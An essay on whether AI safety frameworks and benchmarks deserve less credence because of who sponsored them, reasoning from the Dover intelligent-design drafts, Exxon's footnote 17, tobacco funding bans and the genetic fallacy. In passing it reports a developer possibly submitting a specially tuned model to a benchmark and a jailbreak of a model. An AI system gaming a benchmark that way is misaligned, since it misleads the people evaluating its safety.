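# Should AI Safety Frameworks and Benchmarks Be Discounted Because of Who Sponsored Them? The Lesson of the Dover Intelligent Design Case

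## What the Dover court decided and what it used origins to prove

AI companies write many of the documents that outsiders use to judge whether AI is safe. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published rules for which AI risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It is one kind of evaluation, which is any test of what a model can do or tends to do, including tests for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. Advocacy groups and their donors also write or fund such work.

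A sponsor is anyone who writes, funds, commissions or promotes a framework or benchmark. Most sponsors have a stake, meaning that they gain or lose money, power or support for their cause depending on how the work comes out. Readers who know this may want to believe the work less because of its provenance (who wrote it, who paid for it, and what earlier versions it grew out of). It is hard to say in general how much less they should believe it, if at all. The Dover case is a useful place to start because people traced the provenance of a text in great detail, and a judge had to decide, in writing, what followed from it.

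In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, federal trial judge John E. Jones III held that a public school board in Pennsylvania had violated the US Constitution by presenting intelligent design to biology students as an alternative to evolution (Jones, 2005). Intelligent design is the claim that living things are too complex to have evolved by natural means and must be the work of an intelligent designer. Jones found that it is not science and that it "cannot uncouple itself from its creationist, and thus religious, antecedents". Some of his strongest evidence for the second finding came from old drafts of a textbook.

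### The policy, the lawsuit and the earlier rulings

On October 18, 2004, the board of the Dover Area School District, which had about 3,700 students, voted 6 to 3 to make students aware of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories, including intelligent design. The board then had a short statement drawn up for ninth-grade biology classes. It used the statement to tell students that evolution is a theory and "not a fact", to describe intelligent design as an explanation of life's origin that differs from Darwin's, and to refer them to a book, *Of Pandas and People*. The biology teachers refused to read the statement aloud, saying they could not present a religious belief as science. Administrators read it to the classes themselves in January 2005.

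Eleven parents had by then sued. The trial ran from September 26 to November 4, 2005, without a jury. Walczak, in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District – A 20-year Retrospective*, recalls that he and the parents' other lawyers decided to examine intelligent design from six directions, only the last of which concerned its origins: evolutionary biology, paleontology, science education, philosophy of science, theology, and the history of the movement behind it.

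Jones reviewed at length the earlier decisions that shaped both sides' arguments. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas ban on teaching evolution. Religious opponents of evolution then turned to laws that required schools to give equal time to the biblical account of creation, and courts rejected those too. Next, they presented creation as a scientific theory called "creation science". In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* (1982), a federal trial court struck down a law that required schools to balance evolution with creation science. The judge found that creation science depended on supernatural intervention, which nobody can test, and that it rested on a "contrived dualism", the assumption that only two explanations of life exist, so that any evidence against evolution counts as evidence for creation. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a similar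 Louisiana law, which made the prohibition national. After that decision in June 1987, anyone who wanted a book about creation in public-school science classes had a strong reason not to call its subject creation.

### How the drafts came to light

*Of Pandas and People* first appeared in 1989, with a second edition in 1993. Its publisher, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics, described itself in its public tax filings as a Christian organisation. The philosopher Barbara Forrest of Southeastern Louisiana University, the parents' expert on the history of the intelligent design movement, wanted to show that the book itself had begun as a creationist text.

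Staff at the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a group that defends the teaching of evolution, helped her search. By early 2005 they had found that the people behind the book called their project "creationist" in the early 1980s and chose the label "intelligent design" very late. This evidence was circumstantial, and nobody on the parents' side knew whether any early draft survived. Matzke, in NCSE's *Design on Trial* (2006), writes that the breakthrough came in April, when the group's archivist found a 1987 prospectus for a textbook titled *Biology and Origins*, in which the publisher promised to give students "the scientific rationale for creation". Forrest, in NCSE's *My Role in Kitzmiller v Dover* (2006), instead credits a 1981 newspaper advertisement in which the publisher sought authors for a textbook on both evolution and creation. Whichever clue came first, the lawyers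 subpoenaed everything the publisher had on the book's development.

The publisher asked a federal court in Texas to quash the subpoena, lost, and then produced thousands of pages. According to NCSE's *Subpoena to FTE for Drafts of "Of Pandas and People"*, these included five drafts: *Creation Biology* (1983), *Biology and Creation* (1986), *Biology and Origins* (1987), and two versions of *Of Pandas and People* from 1987, one in creationist language and one in intelligent design language.

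The people who traced this history had a stake in the case. NCSE advised the parents' legal team without charge from the start, and Matzke notes that Forrest sat on its board of directors. A reader who discounted every finding by an interested party would have to discount hers, even though her conclusions rested on documents from the other side's files. The school board's lawyers were free to challenge her quotations and her choice of passages, but they tried instead to keep her from testifying, and failed. Two of the school board's experts testified that intelligent design is not creationism, but Jones found that they relied mainly on "bare assertion" and left the book's drafting history unrebutted.

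### The draft comparison

The change of vocabulary between the drafts and the published book could prove something only if they were versions of the same work, so the comparison had to establish that first. In *Supplement to Expert Witness Report*, Forrest (2005) compared the tables of contents of the 1983 draft and the 1993 edition and found that each had six chapters on nearly the same subjects. She also used a computer program by Wesley Elsberry of NCSE to search for shared passages. It listed a match when a stretch of at least ten words had at least six in common, and it counted two words as alike if three-quarters of their characters agreed. Longer and more numerous matches give more confidence that the later text descends from the earlier one. Whole sentences still had the same word order after ten years of revision.

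Forrest then compared how each version defined its central idea. Every definition opened with the claim that forms of life "began abruptly" and ended with the same examples: fish with fins and scales, and birds with feathers, beaks and wings. The table shows what changed between the opening claim and the examples.

| Text | Term it defines | Cause of life's abrupt beginning |
|---|---|---|
| *Biology and Creation* (1986) | "Creation" | "the agency of an intelligent creator" |
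| *Biology and Origins* (1987) | "Creation" | "the agency of an intelligent Creator" |
| *Of Pandas and People* (creationist draft, 1987) | "Creation" | "the agency of an intelligent Creator" |
| *Of Pandas and People* (published, 1993) | "Intelligent design" | "an intelligent agency" |

Jones called the definitions identical. Forrest called them "almost identical", which is more exact, because somebody had replaced the Creator with an agency. Jones had reasons to think the new wording was still religious, though a defender of the book could argue that removing a creator is precisely what makes a religious claim neutral. The published book still traced life to a "master intellect", and the board's two expert biologists, Michael Behe and Scott Minnich, both said they personally believed the designer was God. Witnesses for both sides, including two of the board's experts, recognised the definition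 as the doctrine of special creation, which holds that each kind of animal appeared separately and fully formed. Behe said the passage only described what the fossil record looks like, but Jones rejected that reading because the passage is a conclusion about how life began.

The revisers made the same substitution throughout the rest of the text. Jones counted about 150 uses of "creationism", "creationist" and related words in the early drafts, which the revisers systematically replaced. Forrest's examples show that they changed little else. Where the 1987 draft has creationists pointing to an intelligent creator "shaping clay into living form", the 1993 edition has design proponents pointing to intelligence shaping the same clay. Forrest showed the court a graph in which the older words became less frequent and "design" more frequent from draft to draft, according to ACLU's *Expert Witness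 in Kitzmiller v. Dover Says Intelligent Design is Disguised Creationism*.

Three of the five drafts came from 1987. Forrest realised that two of them, both versions of *Of Pandas and People*, were written before and after *Edwards*, the Supreme Court's June 1987 ruling. The earlier version used creationist terms throughout, which the later one replaced with the terms of intelligent design. Forrest found that the revisers had also added a footnote citing the ruling. She told the court on October 5, 2005 that the revision followed the ruling, as the Associated Press reported in The New York Times' *Witness* (2005).

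The later draft also contains a slip, "cdesign proponentsists", where the earlier text had "creationists". Somebody had replaced the middle of the old word with "design proponents" and left its first letter and its ending. NCSE's *Cdesign Proponentsists* traces the passage through all five drafts, from 1983 to the slip itself. Jones's findings did not depend on the slip. The three points he called "astonishing" were the shared definition, the systematic replacement and the timing. The slip is useful mainly because it shows at a glance that the edit was mechanical.

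From these points Jones inferred that the publisher had changed the words "without any corresponding change in content". This is relabelling, which means changing a document's key terms while leaving its claims the same. The publisher had two other explanations. One was that by dropping the words "creation" and "creationism" it had rejected creationism itself. The unchanged definition counts against that, because people who abandon a doctrine do not usually keep its definition under a new name. The other was that "creation" had been only a "placeholder" until the authors found a better term, as the publisher's president, Jon Buell, said in his deposition. If so, one would expect the authors to have used the word loosely and without much attachment. But Forrest found early documents that used "creation" and "intelligent design" side by side as synonyms, and a reviewer's note in the margin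 of the 1983 draft that recommended adding the word "creationist" so that readers would have no doubt which alternative to evolution the authors meant.

The timing alone would have been weak evidence, because a publisher that rewrites a book after a court decision may have changed its views rather than disguised them. Relabelling was the better explanation because the vocabulary changed suddenly, the publisher had an obvious legal motive to change it, and the arguments stayed in place. But "no change in content" is a slight overstatement. The early drafts discussed at length the view that the earth is only thousands of years old, while the 1993 version only briefly acknowledged that design proponents disagree about the earth's age. Forrest's statement that the creationist content had not changed "appreciably" fits the evidence better.

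### What the court used origins to prove

The drafts were part of a larger body of evidence about the origins of intelligent design and the Dover policy. Jones used that evidence for several purposes, which are easy to confuse because they all supported the same verdict.

The court used the history of the drafts partly to establish what intelligent design is. The board's lawyers objected that board members had never met the publisher's president and knew nothing about the drafts, so the history could not count against them. Jones answered in footnote 5 of the opinion that the lawyers had mistaken the purpose of the evidence. The court in *McLean* had treated the writings of creation-science advocates and the mission statements of their organisations as bearing on "the threshold question of what creation science was", without asking whether Arkansas officials had read them. The drafts likewise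 showed what intelligent design was, regardless of what anybody in Dover knew or intended.

The Wedge Document is also evidence of ancestry. It was a strategy paper from the Discovery Institute, the think tank that led the intelligent design movement. Two of its goals were to "defeat scientific materialism" and to replace it with a "theistic understanding" of nature. Jones read it as a statement of the movement's aims. It is weaker evidence than the drafts, which connect the wording of one text to that of another, because people can hold religious goals and still put forward an argument that does not derive from them.

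Jones also used the policy's history to judge how the policy would look to the public. The law at the time required him to ask whether a reasonable observer who knew that history would see the policy as a government endorsement of religion. The test concerned the message the policy conveyed, so the observer did not have to work out what the board intended. Jones also admitted 225 letters to the editor and 62 editorials from the two local newspapers as evidence of how the community perceived the policy, and expressly not for the truth of anything in them. By the parents' count, 146 of the letters and 45 of the editorials discussed the policy in religious terms.

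The third use was to establish the board's purpose. The drafts were almost no help here because the board members had not seen them, so Jones relied on what the members had said and done. Alan Bonsell, the board's president in 2004, had named creationism as his top issue at a board retreat in January 2002. William Buckingham, who chaired the curriculum committee, told a public meeting in June 2004 that someone had died on a cross 2,000 years earlier and asked whether anyone could take a stand for him. Buckingham later collected $850 at his church to buy copies of *Pandas* for the school. The money went through Bonsell's father, and when lawyers questioned Bonsell and Buckingham under oath, both concealed that they knew where it came from.

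Jones also compared the board's stated purpose with its conduct. The board said it wanted to improve science education, but it did not consult scientists or listen to its own science teachers. Several members who voted for the policy could not say what intelligent design was, and one kept calling it "intelligence design" on the witness stand. Jones concluded that the stated purpose was "a sham".

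On this question, the drafts that mattered were those of the classroom statement. The assistant superintendent's early version described evolution as the "dominant scientific theory" and mentioned gaps for which there was "yet" no evidence. The board removed the description and struck out "yet". Losing that one word made questions that science had not answered so far sound like permanent failures, whereas about 150 substitutions in *Pandas* left its argument unchanged. The number of words changed in a revision is therefore a poor guide to how much the document's meaning has changed.

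### The finding that intelligent design is not science

These findings showed that intelligent design is a form of creationism and that the board adopted it for religious reasons. Neither point shows that its arguments are bad. Jones considered the content separately. He wrote that the arguments for intelligent design "may be true", and the court took no position on that. But he found that they fail as science on three grounds, any one of which would have been enough.

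The first ground is that intelligent design relies on supernatural causes, whereas science has for centuries confined itself to testable natural explanations. Behe had written that it is "implausible that the designer is a natural entity", and he conceded on cross-examination that his broader definition of science would also admit astrology. Jones again cited the Wedge Document as evidence that the movement wanted to change the rules of science, so the finding relied partly on the movement's origins. But the concessions of the board's own experts would have been enough to support it.

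The second ground is the contrived dualism from *McLean*. Behe's main argument was that some biological systems are "irreducibly complex" and could not have evolved by small steps, because they stop working if any one part is missing. Even if he was right about a given system, that would count against only one account of how it evolved. It would not be evidence of a designer, because every other natural explanation would remain open, including ones nobody has thought of. Minnich conceded as much when he said that irreducible complexity is a test of evolution. Jones noted that creation science had failed because of the same mistake, but the mistake is logical and would be just as serious in an argument with no religious origins.

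The third ground is that scientists had already answered the movement's criticisms of evolution. Behe had called the chain of proteins that clots blood irreducibly complex, but whale and dolphin blood clots without one part of the chain, and puffer fish blood clots without three. He had also claimed that science would never explain how the immune system evolved. The parents' lawyers showed him 58 peer-reviewed publications and several books on the subject, and he replied that they were not "good enough". This part of the ruling does not depend on who wrote *Pandas* or why.

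### Why origin could settle the legal question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars any law "respecting an establishment of religion", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies this rule to states and their school boards. In 2005, courts applied it mainly through two tests. Under the endorsement test, they considered what message a policy would send to an informed observer. Under the *Lemon* test, from a 1971 case, they considered whether a policy had a secular purpose and whether its main effect was to advance religion. A policy that lacked a secular purpose failed the *Lemon* test whatever its effect. Once Jones had found that the Dover policy lacked one, he described any further inquiry as "unnecessary" and examined the policy's effect only for completeness.

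Origin was therefore decisive. A school board that sets out to promote a religious belief breaks the law even if every sentence in its textbook is correct. The finding about science still mattered, because a policy with real scientific content might have had an educational effect. Jones found no such content, so he concluded that the policy's only real effect was to advance religion.

The prohibition applied only to the classroom. Gillen, one of the board's trial lawyers, complained afterwards that Jones meant to permanently end any discussion of these issues in science education. That is a fair description for public-school science classes, but Jones also wrote that people should continue to study and debate intelligent design.

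The legal tests used in the Dover case no longer apply. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a case about a high-school football coach who prayed on the field after games, the Supreme Court said it had long ago abandoned both *Lemon* and the endorsement test. It told courts to look to historical practices and understandings instead. The justices did not overrule *Edwards*, and a public school that taught creationism as science would still face serious legal trouble. But a judge who heard the Dover case today could not base the opinion on how an informed observer would view the policy, and would need another legal basis for examining its purpose. The findings about the drafts would stand under any test because they are findings of fact.

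### From a legal ban to degrees of belief

No equivalent of the Establishment Clause bars anyone from relying on a benchmark because a company wrote it, or from citing a test of a model in public debate because a campaign group paid for it. Readers of a safety framework also want to know whether its claims are true, a question Jones declined to decide about intelligent design. A method that was sufficient for his purposes may therefore fall well short of what they need.

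Some parts of the court's analysis carry over to AI more easily than others. Comparing drafts can show that an AI standard came from a company's earlier policy, just as it showed where *Pandas* came from. Comparing a sponsor's stated purpose with its conduct can show how seriously the sponsor takes that purpose. The informed observer test is much less useful, because what a government appears to endorse by adopting a standard has no bearing on whether the standard measures anything.

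To discount a piece of work is to give it less weight because of where it came from, but people use the word for responses of very different strength. The most severe is to exclude the work. A regulator might refuse to consider any benchmark that a developer had paid for, as the Dover injunction kept intelligent design out of science classes regardless of its merits. A milder response is to treat the work as weaker evidence than the same result from a disinterested source. Someone who would be 90 per cent sure that a model is safe after an independent test might be only 70 per cent sure after the developer's own test. The mildest response is to check the work more carefully before deciding how much weight to give it, by asking for the data, rerunning the test or questioning the researchers.

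These responses differ most in what it takes to undo them. Excluded work stays out however good it turns out to be. A reader who has discounted work because of its sponsor can restore its weight if evidence shows that sponsors of that kind rarely skew their results. A reader who has only checked the work harder because of its provenance can rely on the result of the check instead of the initial suspicion. Jones excluded intelligent design from the classroom, but he judged its scientific standing by examining the biology itself through expert testimony and cross-examination.

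## The case for discounting work because of who is behind it

The parents' lawyers in Dover could subpoena the publisher's drafts and cross-examine the board's experts, but someone who reads a developer's safety framework usually has only the finished document and limited time. People who favour discounting work because of who is behind it start from this difference. They argue that a sponsor can shape research through choices that don't show in the published result, and that readers cannot recheck everything. The strongest version of the view is that readers should exclude such work altogether, because a firm rule also removes the sponsor's reason to pay for it.

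### Choices that readers cannot see

A reader who sees only a study's final method cannot tell whether a sponsor's interests influenced the decisions behind it. *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* (Epstein and Clarke, 2010) opposes excluding work by its source, but it illustrates this problem well. Epstein and Clarke tried to count how many law articles had outside funding, and had to decide how to treat an author who thanks no funder but works for the National Center for State Courts, which takes corporate donations. A sponsor who wanted to expose industry influence might have had them search the donation records, while an industry sponsor might have preferred a narrower rule. Both rules are defensible, and any empirical study involves scores of such decisions.

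Decisions about what to publish are even harder to see. Freudenburg (2005), in *Seeding science, courting conclusions*, recounts how the maker of the painkiller Celebrex supported a study comparing it with ibuprofen and aspirin. The six-month results favoured Celebrex and appeared in a leading medical journal. By his account, the year-long results, which linked the drug to more stomach and heart problems than ibuprofen, were never published. This is selective reporting, which means running or choosing several tests and publishing only the favourable results. Checking the published article for mistakes could not have revealed it.

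Sponsors also choose the researchers. In the 1990s, a large company that was appealing a huge punitive damages award called Freudenburg, a sociologist. The company wanted respectable journals to publish criticism of such awards that it could cite in its appeal. He drafted a paper arguing that adversarial court procedures encourage secrecy and so make risks harder to manage. Nobody pressed him to change his conclusions, but the company decided that the article would not help its case enough to be worth paying for, and he never finished it.

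Freudenburg concluded that the company had looked for scholars whose views it already liked and helped them to publish. Epstein and Clarke likewise think that sponsors more often fund researchers who already agree with them than change researchers' views, and they count this in the researchers' favour. This is a good reason to trust an individual researcher's honesty, but not to trust the resulting body of literature, because a reader could check every published article, find no errors, and still not know about the ones the sponsor dropped.

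The staff who write a developer's safety framework make similar choices, such as how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability before concluding that a model lacks it. They might also consider two thresholds for extra safeguards and pick the one their next model is less likely to cross. The published framework would contain a technical reason for that threshold, and it may be a good one, but an outsider would need the earlier drafts to see what else influenced the choice.

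If readers count each sponsored study at half its value, a rich company can offset the discount by paying for twice as many. Excluding sponsored studies altogether makes the extra spending pointless. The US Supreme Court has done this once, in a footnote, and some medical journals have a policy of doing so.

### Footnote 17 in the Exxon case

In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay about $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. During its long appeal, the company paid for research on how juries set such awards, including one study with 8,000 paid mock jurors. The researchers included the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the law professor Cass Sunstein, who said he took only travel expenses. According to McGarity, in *A movement, a lawsuit, and the integrity of sponsored law and economics*, the researchers insisted on full control over the content, but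 Exxon's lawyers held numerous meetings and commented on research designs and rough drafts. The published studies disclosed the funding. Mauro (2008) reported in *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* that two groups that cited the studies in briefs to the Supreme Court did not disclose it.

In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Court cut the award, by then $2.5 billion, to $507 million. In footnote 17 of the majority opinion, Justice David Souter wrote that the Court was aware of the mock-jury research but "we decline to rely on it" because Exxon had funded part of it. He did not elaborate. McGarity reads the footnote as a warning to future litigants that funding research they can cite is unlikely to win them appeals, and he commends Souter for it. Charles Lifland, a lawyer for Exxon, told Mauro that Souter was only keeping his distance "for appearance's sake". Sunstein,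 whose work the Court had set aside, agreed that Souter should not use research that one side had helped fund.

Other scholars objected. Richard Hasen, an election-law specialist, called the footnote "troubling" because litigants sometimes have to pay for research that nobody else has done. Epstein and Clarke pointed out that it penalises honesty, since Souter could set the studies aside only because their authors had named their funder. Most law journals had no policy on conflicts of interest.

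Epstein and Clarke also found that, in the same opinion, Souter had relied on other studies with industry ties. One used data from RAND, a research institute whose clients and donors included drug and insurance companies. Another had seven authors, four of whom worked for the National Center for State Courts, which had received donations from the ExxonMobil Foundation for at least twenty years. Souter also cited a RAND draft that had not been peer reviewed and was marked on its cover as not to be cited without permission. Epstein and Clarke propose that judges instead ask whether others can replicate a study, whether experts have reviewed it, and whether its authors have disclosed their interests.

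The footnote was also used outside the case it came from. Schachtman Law's *Conflicts of Interest, Footnote 17, and Scientific McCarthyism* (2011) complains that litigants and judges now use it to dismiss studies without considering their merits. Its main example is Judge Jack Weinstein, who cited the Exxon decision in 2008 when he wrote of "commercial bias" in research laboratories generally. The post also accuses medical journals of scrutinising industry's studies more closely than those by scientists who work for people suing the industry.

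These criticisms show that the Court applied its rule inconsistently, which matters much more if the purpose was to keep out biased evidence than if it was deterrence. To deter litigants from commissioning research for their own case, it is enough that they cannot benefit from it. But the footnote was also a weak deterrent, because Exxon won a large reduction and Souter accepted the studies' central claim that punitive awards are unpredictable. McGarity quotes an Exxon employee who observed that the justices' arguments "in part reflected the conclusions of the studies". According to Lifland, the Court had also cited the same research favourably in 2001.

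### Journals that refuse tobacco money

Medical journals have explained their exclusions more fully. *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) announced that *PLoS Medicine* would no longer consider research with tobacco-company support. The *BMJ*, *Heart*, *Thorax* and *BMJ Open* adopted the same policy in 2013. In *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*, their editors, Godlee, Malone and colleagues (2013), answered the objection that disclosure and peer review are enough to protect readers. They wrote that bias and misconduct are "often impossible to detect", and that funding can influence results in "invisible ways".

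They had unusually good evidence for this. The tobacco companies' internal documents showed that the companies had used research for decades to create doubt about the harm from smoking. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes what such documents revealed about individual studies, including biased experimental designs and protocols that researchers had changed after the fact. Many of these documents, like the drafts of *Pandas*, became public only through litigation.

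Editors had long resisted a ban. In 2003 the *BMJ*'s editor defended publishing a tobacco-funded study, writing that "A ban would be antiscience." The *PLoS Medicine* editors expected critics to call their policy "moralistic, unscientific", and they acknowledged that *Tobacco Control*, the leading journal in the field, did not yet have a ban. Its editors saw no sense in singling out tobacco when food and drug companies also had large stakes in research. British American Tobacco also objected, having spent heavily on laboratories to study less harmful products and wanting other scientists to review the findings, according to Tobacco Reporter's *BAT 'disappointed' at BMJ U-turn on tobacco-industry funded research*.

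Godlee and colleagues had already acknowledged the company's argument that its research might be the first to identify a real health benefit, but they gave it little weight because the same companies were still marketing cigarettes. The main drawback of exclusion is that if a tobacco company does find a safer product, readers of these journals will have to wait for someone else to find it again.

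Editors have also struggled to decide what counts as tobacco money. Scimex's *Tobacco industry-backed research is still being published* describes a paper that *BMJ Open* retracted because its funder had taken money from a foundation that Philip Morris International funded. Another researcher had a 2018 grant from a drug company that Philip Morris bought three years later. A European respiratory journal published his study because the grant predated the purchase. *PLOS ONE* published an *Expression of Concern* (2023) about a study that used tongue pressure to predict pneumonia in stroke patients, a result with no obvious benefit to a cigarette company. The editors' only stated concern was that the funder had received tobacco money.

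Journals also disagree on which industries to exclude. *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018) bars tobacco funding but only requires authors to disclose money from drug and e-cigarette companies. BMJ Group reported that only 8 of the 40 journals examined had a tobacco ban.

The reasons for the bans are partly moral. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* admits that the decision involves "an aspect of social justice that would not be viewed as scientific". Editors do not want to lend respectability to an industry whose products kill people, even if a particular study is sound. A similar policy for AI companies would therefore need both a documented record of deceptive research and a judgement that the industry is harmful enough to shun.

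### The tobacco comparison for AI

Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies with tobacco companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They argued that both industries funded academic research to look socially responsible, to influence universities and the questions that scientists ask, and to find "receptive academics who can be leveraged". The last aim is close to what Freudenburg described. They urged universities to discuss whether to accept the money and on what conditions, but did not call for a ban.

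The comparison has since moved from universities to the companies' own safety research. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that AI companies do a large share of this research and have become more secretive about the results. She cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark and released a different one to the public. Readers could not detect such a choice from the score alone.

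Hiscott also cites a study of several prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty and 97 per cent of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. She takes this as a sign of industry's reach, but it also means that a rule excluding everyone with such ties would leave almost nobody to do the research. Hiscott recommends independent institutes and compulsory reporting by developers. She also notes that the comparison with tobacco companies has an important limit, because they spent decades casting doubt on the dangers of their products, while some AI leaders publicly stress the dangers of theirs.

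### Sacks and LeCun on Anthropic's warnings

The best-known attacks on those warnings have come from people who want less regulation. Some critics object to the AI safety movement's intellectual origins, but David Sacks and Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. A large developer may profit from making the public afraid, because strict rules can protect it from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply.

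Sacks was a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he responded to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark had also called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

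Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a rebuttal that the company and the administration "want the same thing", which is for powerful AI to benefit Americans. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company. But anyone who discounts what Anthropic says because of its stake will discount Amodei's assurances for the same reason. The company can answer such a critic only with evidence that does not depend on its word.

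LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar charge two years earlier, when he accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out a large cyberattack, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said those people were using "dubious studies" to get rid of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

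The Stack quoted a security consultant who made a more useful criticism of the same report. He complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single "indicator of compromise", a technical trace, such as a malicious file or address, that would help them recognise the attack. This would be a defect whoever had written the report. Unlike LeCun, whose charge was about motives, the consultant identified a problem that Anthropic could fix, by publishing the traces.

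### Warnings and reassurances under the same rule

Suppose a developer reports one year that its model cannot help hackers, and the next year that a new model can. A reader who excludes all work by interested parties has to ignore both reports. Journals can ban research funded by tobacco companies and still publish plenty of research on smoking. Excluding developers' research on AI would lose much more, because a developer is often the only organisation that has tested its unreleased models or can see how customers misuse the released ones.

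Critics tend to discount either AI companies' reassurances or their warnings, but not both. People who compare the companies with tobacco companies mostly distrust the reassurances, whereas Sacks and LeCun distrust the warnings. Someone who discounts only the warnings will think AI is safer than the evidence as a whole suggests, and discounting only the reassurances leads to the opposite mistake. Hiscott comes closest to treating both alike, since she also considers how companies might benefit from stressing the risks.

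The critics also have stakes. Sacks spoke for an administration at odds with Anthropic over regulation, and LeCun worked for a company that had released open models. By the critics' own reasoning, readers should discount their charges too. LeCun also relied on an interested party in April 2026, when he dismissed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as "BS from self-delusion". According to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he was responding to a post by Aisle, an AI security company, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same work.

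But LeCun is more consistent about policy than about sources. He also condemned the US government's decision in June 2026 to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The block hurt the company he had accused of lobbying for restrictions. He seems to think that governments should not restrict access to AI, whoever gains from it.

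Sacks and LeCun are right that a warning can serve the company that gives it. When Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws, it was also telling potential customers that the product was powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several US government departments were preparing to use a version of the model, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat earlier that year. This does not show that Anthropic exaggerated, because the departments would also want the model if the warning was accurate. Hiscott describes another possible benefit, in what she calls a "cynical interpretation". AI leaders who stress the dangers may convince regulators that only the companies can manage them, and so gain more control over their own oversight.

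Warnings can also backfire, as Anthropic found when the government treated its models as dangerous. That June the White House had a report on a "jailbreak" of Fable (a way around the model's safeguards). Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who said the company was not paying her. She told *The Atlantic* that Fable was "working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). This time the government gave the warning and the developer stood to gain from the reassurance. Moussouris may well have been right, but Anthropic chose whom to ask, and a reader cannot tell whether it would have publicised a less favourable opinion.

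A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look safe and effective, so a reader knows which way its studies are likely to err. An AI developer may want its model to look safe to regulators and powerful to customers, and it may gain or lose from new rules depending on what they require. A reader who knows only that the developer has a stake therefore can't tell whether its report overstates or understates the danger.

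## The case for judging the work and setting its origins aside

A reader who cannot tell which way a developer's interests have biased its report could examine the report itself instead. People who favour this approach hold that an argument is as good as its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it. On this view, a court or journal that excludes work because of its sponsor has failed to check the reasoning and evidence, which is the only part of its job that matters.

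### Where an idea came from and why it is true

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as settling whether it is true. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, or origin, not to genes. Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy*, credits it to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Writing in the 1930s, they had in mind people who confuse the history of a scientific theory with the logic that supports it.

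Philosophers of science distinguish how a theory is discovered from how it is justified. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was no evidence for the ring, but other chemists didn't have to rely on it, because the ring explained which compounds they could and could not make from benzene. Likewise, nobody can refute a theory by showing that its inventor had a bad reason for thinking of it.

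*Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* separates the reasons why people believe a claim from the reasons why it is true, and concludes that a claim's origin has no bearing on its truth. That is correct, but a claim's origin can affect whether we have good reason to believe it. If someone thinks a room is at 20 degrees because of a thermometer, and then finds that the thermometer is broken, the room may still be at 20 degrees, but they have lost their only reason for thinking so. Origins matter in this way whenever a reader has no other evidence, which is common with AI models because most people have read a company's summary of its tests and not the data.

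### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI risk, wrote an essay on when a reader can ignore the source of a claim. *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority* dates it to 14 December 2007. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener might think the geologist 90 per cent likely to be right and the teenager 10 per cent. Then both present full and equally good technical arguments, with references that check out. If the listener knows enough to follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a slight advantage.

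Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Someone who knows only what an expert believes has to reason back along the chain, from the belief to the probable existence of good arguments, and from those to the truth. Someone who already has the argument can leave the expert out. In symbols:

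P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The argument "screens off" the expert, meaning that once a reader knows the argument, the expert's opinion does not change the probability of the claim. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know that it is night.

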